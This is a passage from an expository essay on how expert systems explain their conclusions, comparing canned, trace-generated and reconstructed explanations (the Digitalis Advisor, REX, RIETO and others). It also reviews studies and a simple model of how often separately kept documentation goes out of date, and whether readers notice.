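The `BECOME` command gives a variable a value. In every procedure that uses it, the routine prints "I set", followed by a translation of the variable's name and the value. The program translates the outer `OR` as a choice between alternatives because `OR` tries its clauses in order until one applies. The English has the same steps as the code, in the same order.

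The Advisor's reports on a session follow the trace, as two reports on one imaginary patient in the 1977 thesis show. At the first consultation, the user gave the patient's potassium level as 4. Low potassium increases sensitivity to digitalis, but 4 was not below the program's threshold of 3.7, so the program set the reduction factor for low potassium to 1.00, and the report showed that value. At the follow-up, the level had fallen below the threshold, and the new report showed a factor of 0.67 along with the previous value of 1.00. The same procedure generated both reports, and Swartout wrote neither of them.

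When a physician corrected an earlier answer, the Advisor worked out which results depended on it, recomputed only those, and could then briefly explain what the correction had changed. To do the same with prewritten text, a writer would have to cover every answer a physician might correct, in combination with everything else about the patient.

Generated text reproduces mistakes in the code, which can help people find them. Swartout found that explanations often helped him and his colleagues debug their system. Suppose a programmer typed 0.57 by mistake for the calcium factor. The generated explanation would give 0.57, and a cardiologist might notice that the reduction was too large. A canned explanation would give 0.75, the figure the programmer had intended, so the cardiologist, who is best placed to catch the error, would not see it.

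### An edited threshold

An invented example shows how the two methods respond to an ordinary revision. Suppose a hospital decides that the Advisor is too cautious about calcium. A programmer raises the threshold from 10 to 11 and the reduction factor from 0.75 to 0.80, so that fewer patients get a reduced dose and the reduction is smaller. The procedure also has a canned explanation, which the programmer forgets to change:

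> If serum calcium is above 10, the program multiplies the dose by 0.75, because high calcium makes patients more sensitive to digitalis.

The next patient has a calcium level of 10.5 and is not receiving intravenous calcium. Since 10.5 is not greater than 11, the program sets the factor to 1.00, which means no reduction for calcium, and removes hypercalcemia from its list of reasons.

Suppose a physician who is worried about the patient's calcium asks for an explanation. If the program displays the canned text, the physician will conclude that it has already cut the dose by a quarter, when the dose on the screen is actually a third higher than it would be with that reduction. This makes it less likely that anyone will lower the dose by hand. If the program generates its explanation from the trace, it will print something like "Since the level of serum calcium was not greater than 11, I set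 the factor of reduction due to hypercalcemia to 1.00". The physician can then see that the program has made no allowance for calcium and decide whether to make one.

The canned text isn't wrong for everyone. These are the factors for three patients, none of them receiving intravenous calcium:

| Serum calcium | Factor the program now uses | Factor according to the canned text | Factor in the generated text |
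|---|---|---|---|
| 9.5 | 1.00 | no reduction | 1.00 |
| 10.5 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

The canned text is still correct for a patient with a calcium level of 9.5. At 12 it is slightly wrong, because the dose is about 7 per cent higher than the text implies. It is seriously wrong only for patients between 10 and 11. A programmer who tested the explanation on a patient with normal calcium would find no error, and physicians could use the program for some time before seeing a patient in the 10 to 11 range.

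The canned sentence does have one advantage, which is that it gives a medical reason. The reason is still true after the edit, and the generated text doesn't contain it. A programmer could keep the reason by turning the sentence into a template and having the program copy both numbers from the code:

> If serum calcium is above [threshold], the program multiplies the dose by [factor], because high calcium makes patients more sensitive to digitalis.

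After the edit, this would correctly print 11 and 0.80. Moore and Paris would still rule it out, because a person wrote the words around the blanks. Their rule looks too strict in this example, since the template is still correct after the edit and gives the physician more information than the generated text does. But if the hospital later decided to reduce the dose only when the patient also had poor kidney function, the program would still fill in both numbers correctly, and the sentence would leave out the new condition.

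## The case for a separate explanation process

Writers of canned text and builders of generators both aim to tell the reader what the program does, and they disagree only about how to keep that account accurate. In 1988 Paris, Wick and Thompson questioned that aim in a workshop paper that contrasted the line of reasoning with the line of explanation. Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, later described the line of reasoning as the path the expert system followed and the line of explanation as the path a separate process proposes afterwards. A program's explanation could therefore follow a different path from the one that led to its answer.

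The Digitalis Advisor's line of reasoning about calcium is the steps in its code. A line of explanation for a physician might start with what calcium does to the heart and never mention the program's record-keeping. Paris later wrote a paper with Moore that puts fidelity first among the requirements for an explanation facility, so a person can accept the distinction and still want the explanation to stay close to the reasoning.

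### Who a trace is for

In *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, Wick and Thompson (1992) complained that existing explanation facilities suited knowledge engineers, who build and maintain expert systems, far better than users. The facilities printed little more than the detailed steps of a run, which an engineer needs to find a faulty rule. Wick and Thompson argued that an effective explanation for users often has to reorganise the reasoning substantially and add information that supports the result.

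According to Southwick, most expert systems contain rules that have nothing to do with the field, such as rules that keep internal records, make the program faster, or make the session run more smoothly. These rules clutter a trace, which reports them alongside the rules that matter. A trace also gives a novice the same answer it gives the system's designer.

Builders found easier ways to deal with clutter in explanations than a separate process. In Southwick's review, TEIRESIAS treats rules with high certainty factors as common knowledge and lets the user decide how much of it to leave out. BLAH cuts off the tree of reasoning below a chosen depth, and XPLAIN labels steps with the kind of reader who would want to see them. But filters like these can only remove steps, not put them in a better order or supply an argument that the program never used. XPLAIN also drew on further medical knowledge,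 and Wick called its explanations excellent, though he thought the information in them suited the knowledge engineer best.

### The comparison with human experts

Wick also appealed to the way people explain themselves. Citing the psychologists Ericsson and Simon, he noted that experts can't recall many details of how they solved a problem. When asked for their reasons, they combine the fragments they remember with related knowledge, such as something from a textbook. Wick suggested that this freedom may be part of why human explanations are so good. Lacave and Díez (2004), in *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems*, summarise the same argument, saying that people don't describe every step they took and sometimes add arguments that played no part in reaching the answer.

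I̶t is a weaker argument than it looks.

A cardiologist reconstructs her reasons because she has forgotten the details, whereas an expert system can keep a complete trace. The fact that people can explain well from incomplete memory doesn't justify a program ignoring its trace. A person reconstructing her reasons may also sincerely describe a sounder argument than the one she followed. The comparison does support the more modest point that listeners rarely want every step in order and often benefit from a relevant fact that the speaker didn't need to reach her conclusion.

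### How REX builds an explanation

Wick and Thompson's *Reconstructive Explanation* (1989) treats explaining an answer as a complex problem in its own right. Their prototype, REX (Reconstructive Explainer), leaves the expert system unchanged, so developers don't have to rebuild the program around its explanations, which XPLAIN and Explainable Expert Systems require.

REX has its own description of the field, along with rules that mainly concern causes. According to Barzilay and colleagues, this knowledge is completely separate from the expert system's. Lacave and Díez describe the process in roughly these steps:

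1. The expert system solves the problem and produces a set of clues about its reasoning.
2. A filter decides which clues to pass to the explainer, taking the restrictions of the problem into account.
3. The explainer searches its own knowledge for concepts that justify those clues.
4. Another module translates the result into English.

The explainer builds most of the explanation in the third step. It already has the input, such as the patient's data, and the expert system's conclusion, and it looks for a chain of causes that leads from one to the other. Wick describes this as reconstructing "plausible connections" between the parts of the reasoning that the explainer can observe.

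An invented example shows how this might work if someone attached such an explainer to the Digitalis Advisor in its original form. A patient has a serum calcium of 12. The Advisor sets the reduction factor to 0.75, adds hypercalcemia to its list of reasons and recommends a lower dose. The filter drops the clue about the list, which is only record-keeping, and passes on the calcium level and the reduction. The explainer then finds this chain in its medical knowledge:

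```
serum calcium is 12
  -> calcium is raised
  -> other parts of the heart are more likely to set its pace
  -> digitalis adds to this effect
  -> the risk of a dangerous rhythm rises
  -> the patient should have less digitalis
```

The last module would then translate the chain into English. Only the chain's first and last lines correspond to anything in the Advisor, but the physician gets a medical reason for the lower dose.

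Wick suggested that an explainer could do more than add reasons. If an expert system's strategy is too complicated for a user to understand, the explainer could substitute a more understandable strategy that the program did not use.

### RIETO and the lathe

*Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans* (Kühn and Birk, 1993) describes an extreme case of a separate explanation process. Its system, RIETO, explains plans for shaping metal on a lathe, a machine that spins a workpiece against a cutting tool. A plan sets out how to clamp the workpiece, the order of the cuts, and the tool, speed and feed (how far the tool advances with each rotation) for each cut. RIETO does not use the trace of how the planning program made these choices.

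To gather knowledge, the builders asked an expert to explain a typical case from a filing cabinet, using textbook passages and the expert's own experience. They stored this material as text and gradually turned parts of it into formal rules. One rule requires a cutting speed below 800 and a feed below 0.8 millimetres per rotation for rough cuts in cast iron, because the tool otherwise wears quickly. The rule is linked to this reason and to the text it came from.

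RIETO shares the formal rules with the planning program. Its explanations still count as reconstructive, because it can also use rules that the planner passed over and text that the planner can't interpret. When a user asks why the plan has a certain cutting speed, RIETO puts its rules through four tests:

- The rule's conclusion must concern cutting speed.
- The rule's conditions must hold for this workpiece.
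- The plan must satisfy everything in the rule's conclusion. If the rule limits both speed and feed, RIETO checks both, even though the user asked only about speed.
- Among the rules that remain, RIETO prefers the one that fits the case most specifically.

In a sample session, the user asks why the cutting insert for the second cut is size 15. RIETO answers with a recommendation to use a square insert of that size for cuts with a medium chip section. The user asks why the recommendation is valid, then where it came from, and RIETO names a basic textbook on lathing.

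RIETO can also identify flaws in a plan. If some rules apply but the plan satisfies none of them, RIETO reports that it can't justify the plan's value and lists the rules that support a different one. The user can propose another value with a "Why not?" question, and if every argument supports the proposed value, RIETO reports that it is better than the plan's. An explanation from a trace could not do this by itself, because the trace contains only the rules the planner tried.

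RIETO needs no trace, so it can explain a plan that a person drew up by hand. This makes it more useful in a workshop, but it also shows that RIETO explains plans and not the program that made them.

RIETO's explanations can become outdated when its rules change, because it uses the formal rule to choose an explanation and then displays the stored text linked to it. If a specialist lowered the limit for cast iron from 800 to 600 but didn't update the text, RIETO would test the plan against 600 and show the user a limit of 800.

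### Whether a reconstructed explanation deceives the user

Kühn and Birk themselves raise the objection that a convincing explanation may seem worthless if nothing guarantees that the program used the knowledge shown, or that it will use it on similar problems. They accept this objection for developers, who need a trace to check that the program works correctly.

Kühn and Birk reply that the quality of the plan matters more to end users than how it was produced. They compare the plan that would work best in practice, the plan the planner produced, and the plan the explainer's arguments support. The user wants both the planner's plan and the explainer's plan to be close to the best one, and has less reason to care how close they are to each other. Kühn and Birk also expect the explainer's plan to be closer to the best one, because the planner probably has to ignore some relevant knowledge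 to find any plan at all, while the explainer can apply all of it to one detail.

This last step is doubtful. Choosing the best speed for one cut is easier than planning the whole job, but the best values for each detail, chosen separately, may not combine into a workable plan. Kühn and Birk offer the claim as a reasonable assumption and report no comparison of the plans. RIETO is also less impartial than their reply suggests. They acknowledge that the third test favours the existing plan, because it selects the rules that support that plan. If one rule supports a cutting speed and another opposes it, a "Why?" question returns only the supporting rule, and the user has to ask a further question to discover the disagreement.

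The objection is more serious for a program like the Advisor, because physicians need to know which risks it has already allowed for. Suppose a programmer accidentally disables the calcium check. A patient has a calcium level of 12 and a potassium level of 3.5, which is low enough to increase sensitivity to digitalis. The Advisor multiplies the dose by 0.67 because of the potassium and makes no allowance for calcium. An explainer that receives only the patient's data and the lower dose could make a good medical argument for the reduction based on either condition.

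If the explanation cites calcium, everything it says about the heart will be true and the dose will be lower than usual, but the physician will wrongly believe that the program has allowed for calcium. When the patient's potassium returns to normal, the Advisor will restore the full dose even though the calcium is still high. The explanation also hides this fault, whereas a report generated from the trace would show a reduction for potassium and none for calcium.

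Like canned text, an explainer's separate medical knowledge can stop matching the program. In the earlier example, the hospital raised the Advisor's calcium limit from 10 to 11. If the explainer still treats anything above 10 as high, it can attribute a dose reduction to calcium in a patient at 10.5, when the Advisor reduced the dose only for low potassium. The program has no mistake in this case, but someone changed its limit without changing the explainer's.

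A separate explainer will expose some of this drift, which is an advantage over canned text. Suppose the same patient has normal potassium and no other sensitivity, so the Advisor recommends the full dose. An explainer built like RIETO would find that its knowledge supports a reduction and report that it can't justify the full dose. Someone could then investigate. With canned text, the computer can't detect a conflict between the stored sentence and the program's answer. However, the explainer exposes a conflict only when it can't find an argument for the program's answer, and an explainer that is good at finding arguments will seldom fail.

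### Different readers and different degrees of coupling

Wick and Thompson answered the fidelity objection by making the coupling adjustable, so that an explanation can be required to follow the trace more or less closely. According to Kühn and Birk, REX serves different audiences by letting someone specify the degree of coupling. RIETO has no such setting, and its explanations are always independent of the trace.

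Coupling in REX presumably takes effect in the filter. An engineer could have the filter pass nearly every clue, so the explainer would have to account for each step. For a physician, the filter might pass only a few. In the example of the disabled calcium check, one more clue would prevent the error. If the explainer had to account for a factor of 0.67 due to low potassium, an argument about calcium alone would no longer fit.

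Researchers came to accept part of this case. Wick reports that participants in the 1988 and 1990 workshops on explanation argued heatedly over whether explaining was as central a task for an expert system as solving the problem, and that most participants in 1993 agreed it was. They also concluded that, for "some classes of user", reconstruction could answer some comparative questions, such as why the program had not chosen an alternative, without access to the program's method. People who attend a workshop on explanation are likely to think explanation important, so their agreement is weak evidence about what users need.

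It may also be wrong to adjust coupling to the reader's job. Wick distinguishes a world explanation, which concerns something like how the heart operates, from a decision explanation, which concerns the steps behind an answer. A physician who asks whether a low dose is sensible for a patient needs an argument about the heart, and the program's steps hardly matter. If the same physician asks a minute later whether the program allowed for the calcium, the answer requires the trace, as it would for anyone else. It would be safer to choose the degree of coupling according to the question and to label each answer as either an argument for the dose or a report of how the program set it.

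Southwick holds that a good explanation lets users understand a conclusion well enough to act on it or refute it, and he warns that some explanations satisfy people without giving them what they would need to refute it. A reconstructed argument gives a physician medical grounds for challenging a dose, which a bare trace often doesn't. But the argument gives her no way to discover that the program overlooked something.

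An independent argument can still serve as a second opinion. Wick suggested that an expert system could assign more confidence to a hypothesis that several methods supported. He also thought that trying to justify rules a system had learned from experience might expose exceptions that the learning process had missed. Both uses require an explainer that doesn't copy the program's reasoning, since a copy would provide no independent check.

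There is little evidence from practice to settle the matter. Wick and Thompson argued that their model significantly improved on traditional explanations, but REX was a prototype, and Kühn and Birk report no trial of RIETO with machinists. Lacave and Díez found in 2004 that real applications seldom used the explanation methods researchers had developed, and that most expert systems at the time gave even worse explanations than MYCIN.

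### A second representation filled in during the run

Barzilay and colleagues objected to REX on practical grounds. To construct a causal chain, the explainer has to repeat much of the reasoning that the expert system has just done, so whoever builds the explainer must reproduce a specialist's knowledge of the field. Barzilay and colleagues wanted one person to be responsible for reasoning and another, whom they called a communication engineer, to be responsible for explanation.

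Their compromise keeps a separate representation for explanation, but the expert system fills it in while reasoning. They built it into the Security Assistant, a program that helps software engineers protect a computer system. The Assistant asks about valuable assets and the damage they might suffer, then looks for defences. If no single defence is complete, it works out which attacks could cause the damage and what conditions make them possible, then looks for ways to prevent those conditions.

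The Assistant's rules store knowledge in a form that suits the computer but differs from how people usually talk. One relation has five parts: a defence, its location, the damage it prevents, the places where it does so, and any damage that would cancel the defence. The builders therefore studied a small collection of explanations for non-experts and drew up a simpler model of the field, in which a defence prevents a kind of damage, an attack causes damage, and one kind of damage enables another. The model also records which facts are important, what order to present them in, and which facts make sense only alongside others.

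As the Assistant reasons, extra rules add the case's particular assets, attacks and defences to this model. A text planner then turns the result into English. For a site called Ramstein, the text recommends security measures to stop anyone from substituting a certain data file. The measures prevent illegal local logins, which may enable illegal access. Illegal access may let someone modify the file directly, which may lead to substitution. The planner can print this chain in full for a report, or show only the recommendation on screen with links to the rest.

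Since the contents come from the run, the explainer doesn't have to guess which attack the Assistant considered. But people still make the parts that carry those contents from the rules to the page, and several of these can drift:

| Part | Who makes it | How it can fall out of step |
|---|---|---|
| The simplified model of the field | The communication engineer, from sample explanations by a specialist | The program gains a new kind of reasoning that the model has no place for |
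| The mapping from the program's relations to the model | The communication engineer, with the specialist and the knowledge engineer | A relation changes its meaning, but the mapping stays the same |
| The rules that fill in the model | The knowledge engineer | Someone edits a reasoning rule and forgets the matching rule for explanation |
| The text planner | The communication engineer | The wording or order no longer suits the program's advice |

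The rules that fill in the model are probably the method's weakest point. They sit in the same rule base as the reasoning rules, which makes them easier to find than a passage in a separate file, but the method doesn't require anyone who changes one kind of rule to change the other. If a new reasoning rule recommends a defence and nobody adds a rule to record why, the explanation may omit part of the reasoning.

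Even an up-to-date model leaves things out by design. The Assistant's rules have one relation for likely methods of attack and another for possible ones, but the simplified model has no counterpart to the first. A software engineer deciding how much to spend on a defence might want to know whether the program classified an attack as likely.

Barzilay and colleagues also acknowledge that their method, which explains a finished recommendation, doesn't readily answer a user who asks why the program needs a piece of information, because they did not design the model to follow the program's reasoning. MYCIN could answer that question from its trace.

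## How often separately kept text goes out of date, and whether readers notice

Someone has to remember to update canned text, a separate explainer's medical knowledge and the Security Assistant's explanation rules. How much this matters depends on how often people forget. Swartout, Moore and Paris all warned that explanations could stop matching their programs, but none of them counted how many had. No published study appears to have compared each stored explanation in a working expert system with its rule and reported how many were wrong.

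The evidence is therefore indirect. One paper reports how quickly the rules of a large expert system changed, and several recent studies measure how often text in ordinary software goes out of date when the code changes.

### How quickly XCON's rules changed

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used a program called XCON, originally R1, to work out how to configure the computer systems it made. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that XCON grew to 6,200 rules over seven years and that about half of them changed every year. If each rule had come with a prewritten explanation, someone would have had to recheck around 3,100 explanations a year, or about 12 every working day. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but DEC found it increasingly hard to change, so the company began writing a successor in a new rule language, RIME.

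This figure shows how often text could have started to go out of date, but DEC's programmers may have updated every passage when they changed the rules. The figure is also approximate and may include new rules, which would come with new text. XCON is probably close to the worst case, because a computer manufacturer keeps changing its products. Much of medicine changes more slowly, and MYCIN's RULE009, for example, would need an edit only if bacteriologists revised their views about Neisseria.

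### Outdated text in ordinary software

Programmers write comments, notes that the computer ignores, next to the code they describe. A comment can go out of date in the same way as a canned explanation, but comments are much easier to study because public software projects keep a dated record of every edit.

Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *We Must Have Missed This Comment*, searched the comments of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, for references to functions (named pieces of code) that no longer exist. Their tool, ReCite, checked 83,241 references and searched the project's history to find out what had happened to each missing function. It flagged 869 references (1.0 per cent) as stale. Annotators checked 200 of these and agreed that 178 needed attention.

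Other comments in the kernel were wrong from the start. More than 7,000 references matched no function when programmers first wrote them. Most were harmless, such as abbreviations and names from other software, but in a sample of 400, annotators found 33 misspellings and 32 references to functions already removed or renamed. One comment from 2021 used a name that had disappeared in 2018, probably because its writer copied older text. If the sample is typical, about 570 of the kernel's references were already out of date when written. A program that compared the date of each rule with the date of its explanation would miss these errors, because the code had not changed since the text was written.

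Text written for AI tools also goes out of date. Many projects now include a file, often called CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, that tells an AI coding assistant how the project works. Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, checked such files in 356 projects. They found 18,048 references to code that had existed when someone first added the file, and 230 of these now referred to code that no longer existed. Their checker, DOCER, makes more mistakes than ReCite. When one author inspected 50 flagged references, 32 were out of date, 12 were false alarms and 6 were unclear.

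In an earlier study, *Detecting Outdated Code Element References in Software Repository Documentation*, Tan, Wagner and Treude (2022) built DOCER to check wikis and README files, which introduce a project to its users. They ran it on the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub, a site that hosts software, and on Google's 2,279 projects there. The table compares their results with the newer ones. All the figures are the checkers' raw counts, uncorrected for false alarms.

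| Text examined | References out of date | Projects with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel comments (2026) | 1.0% | a single project |
| Instruction files for AI coding tools (2026) | 1.3% | 23.0% |
| README files and wikis, popular GitHub projects (2022) | 3.9% | 28.9% |
| README files and wikis, Google's GitHub projects (2022) | 2.7% | 5.4% |

The middle column could be used to defend canned text, and the last column to support Swartout's case against it. The popular projects had about 220 references each on average, so if 3.9 per cent of references had gone stale at random, nearly every project would have had at least one stale reference, but 71 per cent had none. A few very large projects may account for part of the gap, but stale references are clearly concentrated in particular projects, presumably those where nobody maintains the documentation. The average rate is therefore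 a poor guide to any one program.

These checkers also miss a lot because they search only for names that have disappeared. None would detect the hospital's raised calcium threshold, since the program still has a variable for serum calcium and only the number has changed.

*DocPrism* (Xu, Wahab and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool of the same name that uses a language model to look for contradictions of any kind between a function and its documentation. The researchers ran it on 1,991 documented functions from 20 popular and actively maintained projects, then checked every function it flagged. They confirmed contradictions in 211, or about 11 per cent. In one, the documentation described the result as the highest position in a list plus one, but the code returned just the highest position.

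Eleven per cent is a minimum, because nobody checked the functions that DocPrism had passed. But it doesn't measure how often documentation goes out of date, because some of the documentation may have been wrong from the beginning, and some may be right while the code has a bug. Xu and colleagues point out that it is often impossible to tell which is wrong without knowing the project well.

Another approach is to check whether edits to code also update the documentation. De Michele and Tantithamthavorn (2026), in *Documentation Drift in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, did this for coding agents, which are AI systems that write code and submit it to a project. Of the 29,669 sets of changes they examined, submitted between December 2024 and August 2025, 63.2 per cent changed code without changing any documentation file. The rate ranged from 48 per cent for Claude Code to 73 per cent for Devin.

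This figure overstates the problem. Many of the changes needed no new documentation, especially those that only reorganised code. The count also covered only separate documentation files, so an agent that updated the comment beside the code was counted as having updated nothing. There is no comparable figure for people, who may do no better.

When an agent had changed a file without updating documentation, a later change to that file came with a documentation update within 90 days only 24 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for files whose earlier change had included one. Some projects update documentation more often than others, but De Michele and Tantithamthavorn still found a gap of about 19 percentage points when they compared files within the same project. The estimate is imprecise (from 3 to 35 points), and a later update may concern different code. Still, it suggests that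 once someone skips an update, others tend to keep skipping it.

### Malfunctioning clinical alerts

The alert rules in modern hospital systems are the closest current equivalent of MYCIN and the Digitalis Advisor. *Analysis of Clinical Decision Support System Malfunctions* (Wright et al., 2016) describes four failures at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. An alert to monitor thyroid function in patients taking the heart drug amiodarone stopped working after another system changed its internal code for the drug. An alert about testing children for lead stopped after someone accidentally edited its rule. A software upgrade produced many spurious alerts, and a fault in an external drug classification caused another alert to suggest antiplatelet drugs, such as aspirin, for patients already taking one.

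Such failures are common. Wright and colleagues also surveyed chief medical information officers, the physicians who oversee hospitals' clinical software, and 93 per cent of respondents had experienced at least one malfunction.

In the aspirin case, the text the clinician read was wrong for the patient because of faulty drug data, not because someone had forgotten to update the message. The lead alert is closer to drift, since its rule changed while its purpose stayed the same. But it failed by no longer appearing, and a clinician normally sees an alert's explanation only when the alert appears. These cases show that alert logic breaks by accident, but they don't show how often a working alert's text disagrees with its logic.

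Three of the four failures began outside the rule, so a policy of rereading an explanation whenever its rule changes would not have prompted anyone to check it.

### A model of how drift adds up

None of these studies reports what share of a rule-based program's explanations would be wrong after a few years. A small model can show what that share depends on, but it is only an illustration because its value for editors' care is a guess.

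Suppose people edit each rule r times a year on average, at random moments, and every explanation is correct at the start. Each edit leaves the explanation correct with probability u, either because the edit didn't change anything the text describes or because the editor updated the text. For example, if half of all edits change something the text describes and editors forget to update the text after one in five of those edits, u is 0.9.

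By year t, a rule has had at least one edit with probability 1 − e^(−rt). Its explanation is then stale if the latest edit left it wrong, which has probability 1 − u. Multiplying the two gives:

```
stale share = (1 - u)(1 - e^(-rt))
```

If each rule changes about once every two and a half years (r = 0.4), 3.3 per cent of explanations are stale after one year and 7.0 per cent after three. The rate for XCON comes from the finding that about half its rules changed each year. If those edits fell at random, e^(−r) was 0.5, so r was about 0.69.

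An explanation often passes through several rules, as MYCIN's does when a user keeps typing WHY. If each rule's text is stale with probability s, independently of the others, an explanation that uses six of them has at least one stale part with probability 1 − (1 − s)^6. With u at 0.9, the results are:

| | r = 0.4 | r = 0.69 (XCON) |
|---|---|---|
| One rule's text, after 1 year | 3.3% | 5.0% |
| One rule's text, after 3 years | 7.0% | 8.8% |
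| One rule's text, in the long run | 10% | 10% |
| Six-rule explanation, after 1 year | 18% | 26% |
| Six-rule explanation, after 3 years | 35% | 42% |
| Six-rule explanation, in the long run | 47% | 47% |

In this model, XCON's faster rate of change, r, makes the stale share approach its ceiling sooner but doesn't raise the ceiling, which depends entirely on how careful the editors are. A hospital worried about text going out of date would benefit more from careful editing than from fewer edits.

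No study provides a good value for u. The 36.8 per cent of agents' changes that included a documentation file can't be used for u, because it would imply that 63 per cent of explanations eventually become wrong, and many of the changes without one needed no new text. The 11 per cent of functions with contradictory documentation is close to the model's 10 per cent ceiling only by coincidence, since those contradictions include bugs and text that was never right.

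The model also rests on the optimistic assumption that an editor who handles an edit properly fixes whatever earlier editors missed. If editors never notice old mistakes, an explanation stays correct only until the first edit that makes it wrong, and the stale share becomes 1 − e^(−r(1−u)t). At XCON's rate, that is 19 per cent after three years and 50 per cent after ten, and it keeps rising towards 100.

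Real projects seem to fall in between. The coding agents tend to keep skipping updates, which fits the pessimistic version. But Tan and colleagues traced the full history of 800 popular projects and found 23,588 references that had been out of date at some point. People had resolved about 39 per cent of them by editing or deleting the documentation.

The model probably overestimates how often six-rule explanations contain stale text, because it assumes that stale text is spread at random, while on GitHub it clusters. If the same neglect affected all six rules together, the chance of a stale part after three years would be about 7 per cent instead of 35 at the slower rate of editing. Stale explanations would then be concentrated in neglected programs, and well-kept ones would have almost none. This would be somewhat reassuring for the hospital with a named specialist for each module, but bad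 for a physician who cannot tell which kind of program she is using.

### Whether readers notice

Outdated text in software can survive for a long time, though most of it would be corrected if readers noticed and reported it. In the popular GitHub projects, the references that were out of date in 2022 had been so for 4.7 years on average. This average overstates the typical delay, because long-lasting errors are more likely to be present on the day of the count. Of the references that were eventually fixed, a little under half were fixed within a month, but in many of those cases programmers had deleted a large amount of code and then restored it.

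A comment in the Linux kernel from January 2010 mentions a function, `hw_perf_group_sched_in()`, that a programmer removed that April. The comment was still there, next to a line of code that could no longer have any effect, when Sun and colleagues scanned the kernel some 15 years later. A maintainer who received one of their other corrections replied, "We must have missed this comment ... a few years ago." These comments remained even though kernel programmers are highly expert readers and, unlike physicians, have the code in front of them.

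Some readers notice outdated documentation but don't report it. Tan and colleagues cite a 2017 survey in which 93 per cent of respondents had encountered incomplete or outdated documentation, while 60 per cent of contributors said they rarely or never worked on documentation. *Does My README File Need To Be Updated?* (2026) cites a survey in which developers ranked outdated documentation as a top problem. Developers evidently know that some documentation is out of date, but this doesn't tell them which parts. A reader who has learned to distrust documentation may also ignore a correct explanation.

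Finding out which parts are wrong takes time. Xu and colleagues needed 5 to 15 minutes to check each function that DocPrism had flagged, even though the tool highlighted the suspicious words and its output included reasons for each flag. Few physicians would spend that long on an alert, even if they could read the code.

People may also accept an explanation without examining it. *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) describes an experiment in which an experimenter with five pages to copy asked to go ahead of people who were about to use a photocopier. When the experimenter gave no reason, 60 per cent agreed. When the reason was being in a rush, 94 per cent agreed, and 93 per cent agreed when it was "because I have to make copies", which is true of anyone who wants to use a photocopier.

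The effect disappeared when the favour was larger. With 20 pages to copy, 24 per cent agreed when given no reason, 24 per cent when given the empty reason and 42 per cent when given the real one. This suggests that people do examine a reason when they have something to lose. The larger favour is therefore the more relevant case for medicine, where a wrong dose of digitalis can harm a patient.

Eiband and colleagues (2019) tested the idea on software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. Their 30 participants used a prototype that gave nutrition recommendations with no explanation, an empty explanation or a real one. The empty explanations produced about as much trust as the real ones. With only 30 people across three groups, the study could easily have missed a difference, so it only hints that the effect carries over to software.

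Unlike an empty explanation, a stale one makes false claims. Morrison and colleagues (2024) studied something closer to this in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (XAI is short for explainable AI). They asked 136 people to identify bird species with the help of an AI system whose explanations could be wrong even when its advice was right. The wrong explanations affected how people used the advice, and the effect depended on their expertise. The hospital's outdated calcium text is similar, except that a birdwatcher can compare the explanation with the picture of the bird, while a physician never sees the code that the prewritten text describes.

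These experiments measure whether people trust an explanation. Whether it deserves their trust depends on whether it matches the program, and the only way to find out is to compare the two. Moore and Paris conflated trust with deserved trust when they wrote that people can trust an explanation only if it is accurate. This is doubtful as a description of how people behave, since some of Eiband's participants seem to have trusted empty explanations. It is still a reasonable standard, and it matters more if readers can't apply it themselves. A hospital therefore can't use its physicians' satisfaction as a sign that its explanations are up to date.

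### Automatic checks for mismatches

A computer can do some of the comparing. In *Wait, wasn't that code here before?*, Tan, Wagner and Treude (2023) turned DOCER into a tool that scans a project's documentation whenever someone submits a change on GitHub. It is much better to get a warning then, while the person who made the change still remembers it, than to find the error years later.

False alarms are the main difficulty. When the same researchers sent reports of outdated references to 15 Google projects, four responded positively, four replied that nothing was wrong, and seven hadn't answered by publication. In one false alarm, programmers had removed a setting from the code, but some users still needed the instructions about it.

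Some checkers avoid false alarms by looking for only a few kinds of mismatch. Xu and colleagues describe two recent ones, MPChecker and RustC4, whose reported mismatches are real more than 95 per cent of the time. Each works in a single programming language and checks only particular kinds of statement, such as the range of numbers a function will accept. A narrow scope doesn't guarantee accuracy, though. An older tool that checked comments about locks and function calls was right in 61 per cent of its reports, and another that checked whether a value could be missing was right in 48 per cent.

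Language models do badly when simply asked to find any inconsistency between code and its documentation. In tests by Xu and colleagues, LLaMA 3.1 and GPT-4.1 flagged between 82 and 97 per cent of functions, largely because they reported details that were sensibly omitted from the documentation. DocPrism has the model sort the inconsistencies it reports by type, then discards those about missing detail. This reduced the share of functions flagged to 17 per cent, and 63 per cent of those flags were correct. Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

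Published accuracy figures can also be misleading. C4RLLaMA, previously the leading tool, was right 83 per cent of the time on a standard set of test cases but 8 per cent of the time on real code. The standard cases paired old documentation with new code in combinations that had never existed in any project. When Sun and colleagues tried the tool on 400 references in the kernel, it flagged 335 as stale, although only 180 were.

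A hospital could tolerate DocPrism's error rate. Nobody has tested it on rule explanations, but if it performed equally well on 200 of them, it would flag 34, of which about 21 would be real errors. At 5 to 15 minutes each, a specialist could review all 34 in a working day or less. The hospital still couldn't assume that the other 166 were correct.

An expert system should be easier to check than ordinary software because its rules all have the same form. A short program could compare the numbers in each canned explanation with those in its rule. That check would have caught the raised calcium threshold, but not an added condition such as the one about kidney function.

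Correcting an outdated comment is harder than detecting one. ReCite also uses a language model to suggest corrected comments. Annotators judged 42.5 per cent of the suggestions usable as written and another 46.5 per cent helpful but in need of editing. The rest were for comments that did not need this kind of repair. Kernel maintainers have accepted 50 of the 75 corrections that Sun and colleagues submitted. Only 15 of those 50 used ReCite's wording unchanged, and people edited or wrote the others.

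One of the suggestions that needed editing shows why a person should read them. A comment in the code for a graphics card described one function as a helper for another, which programmers had since renamed. ReCite correctly found the new name and put it in the comment. But the renamed function no longer did anything, so it needed no helper, and the right repair was to delete the comment. The updated comment would still have been wrong, but a checker that looks for missing names would have passed it.

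## Whether generated text is always true to the program

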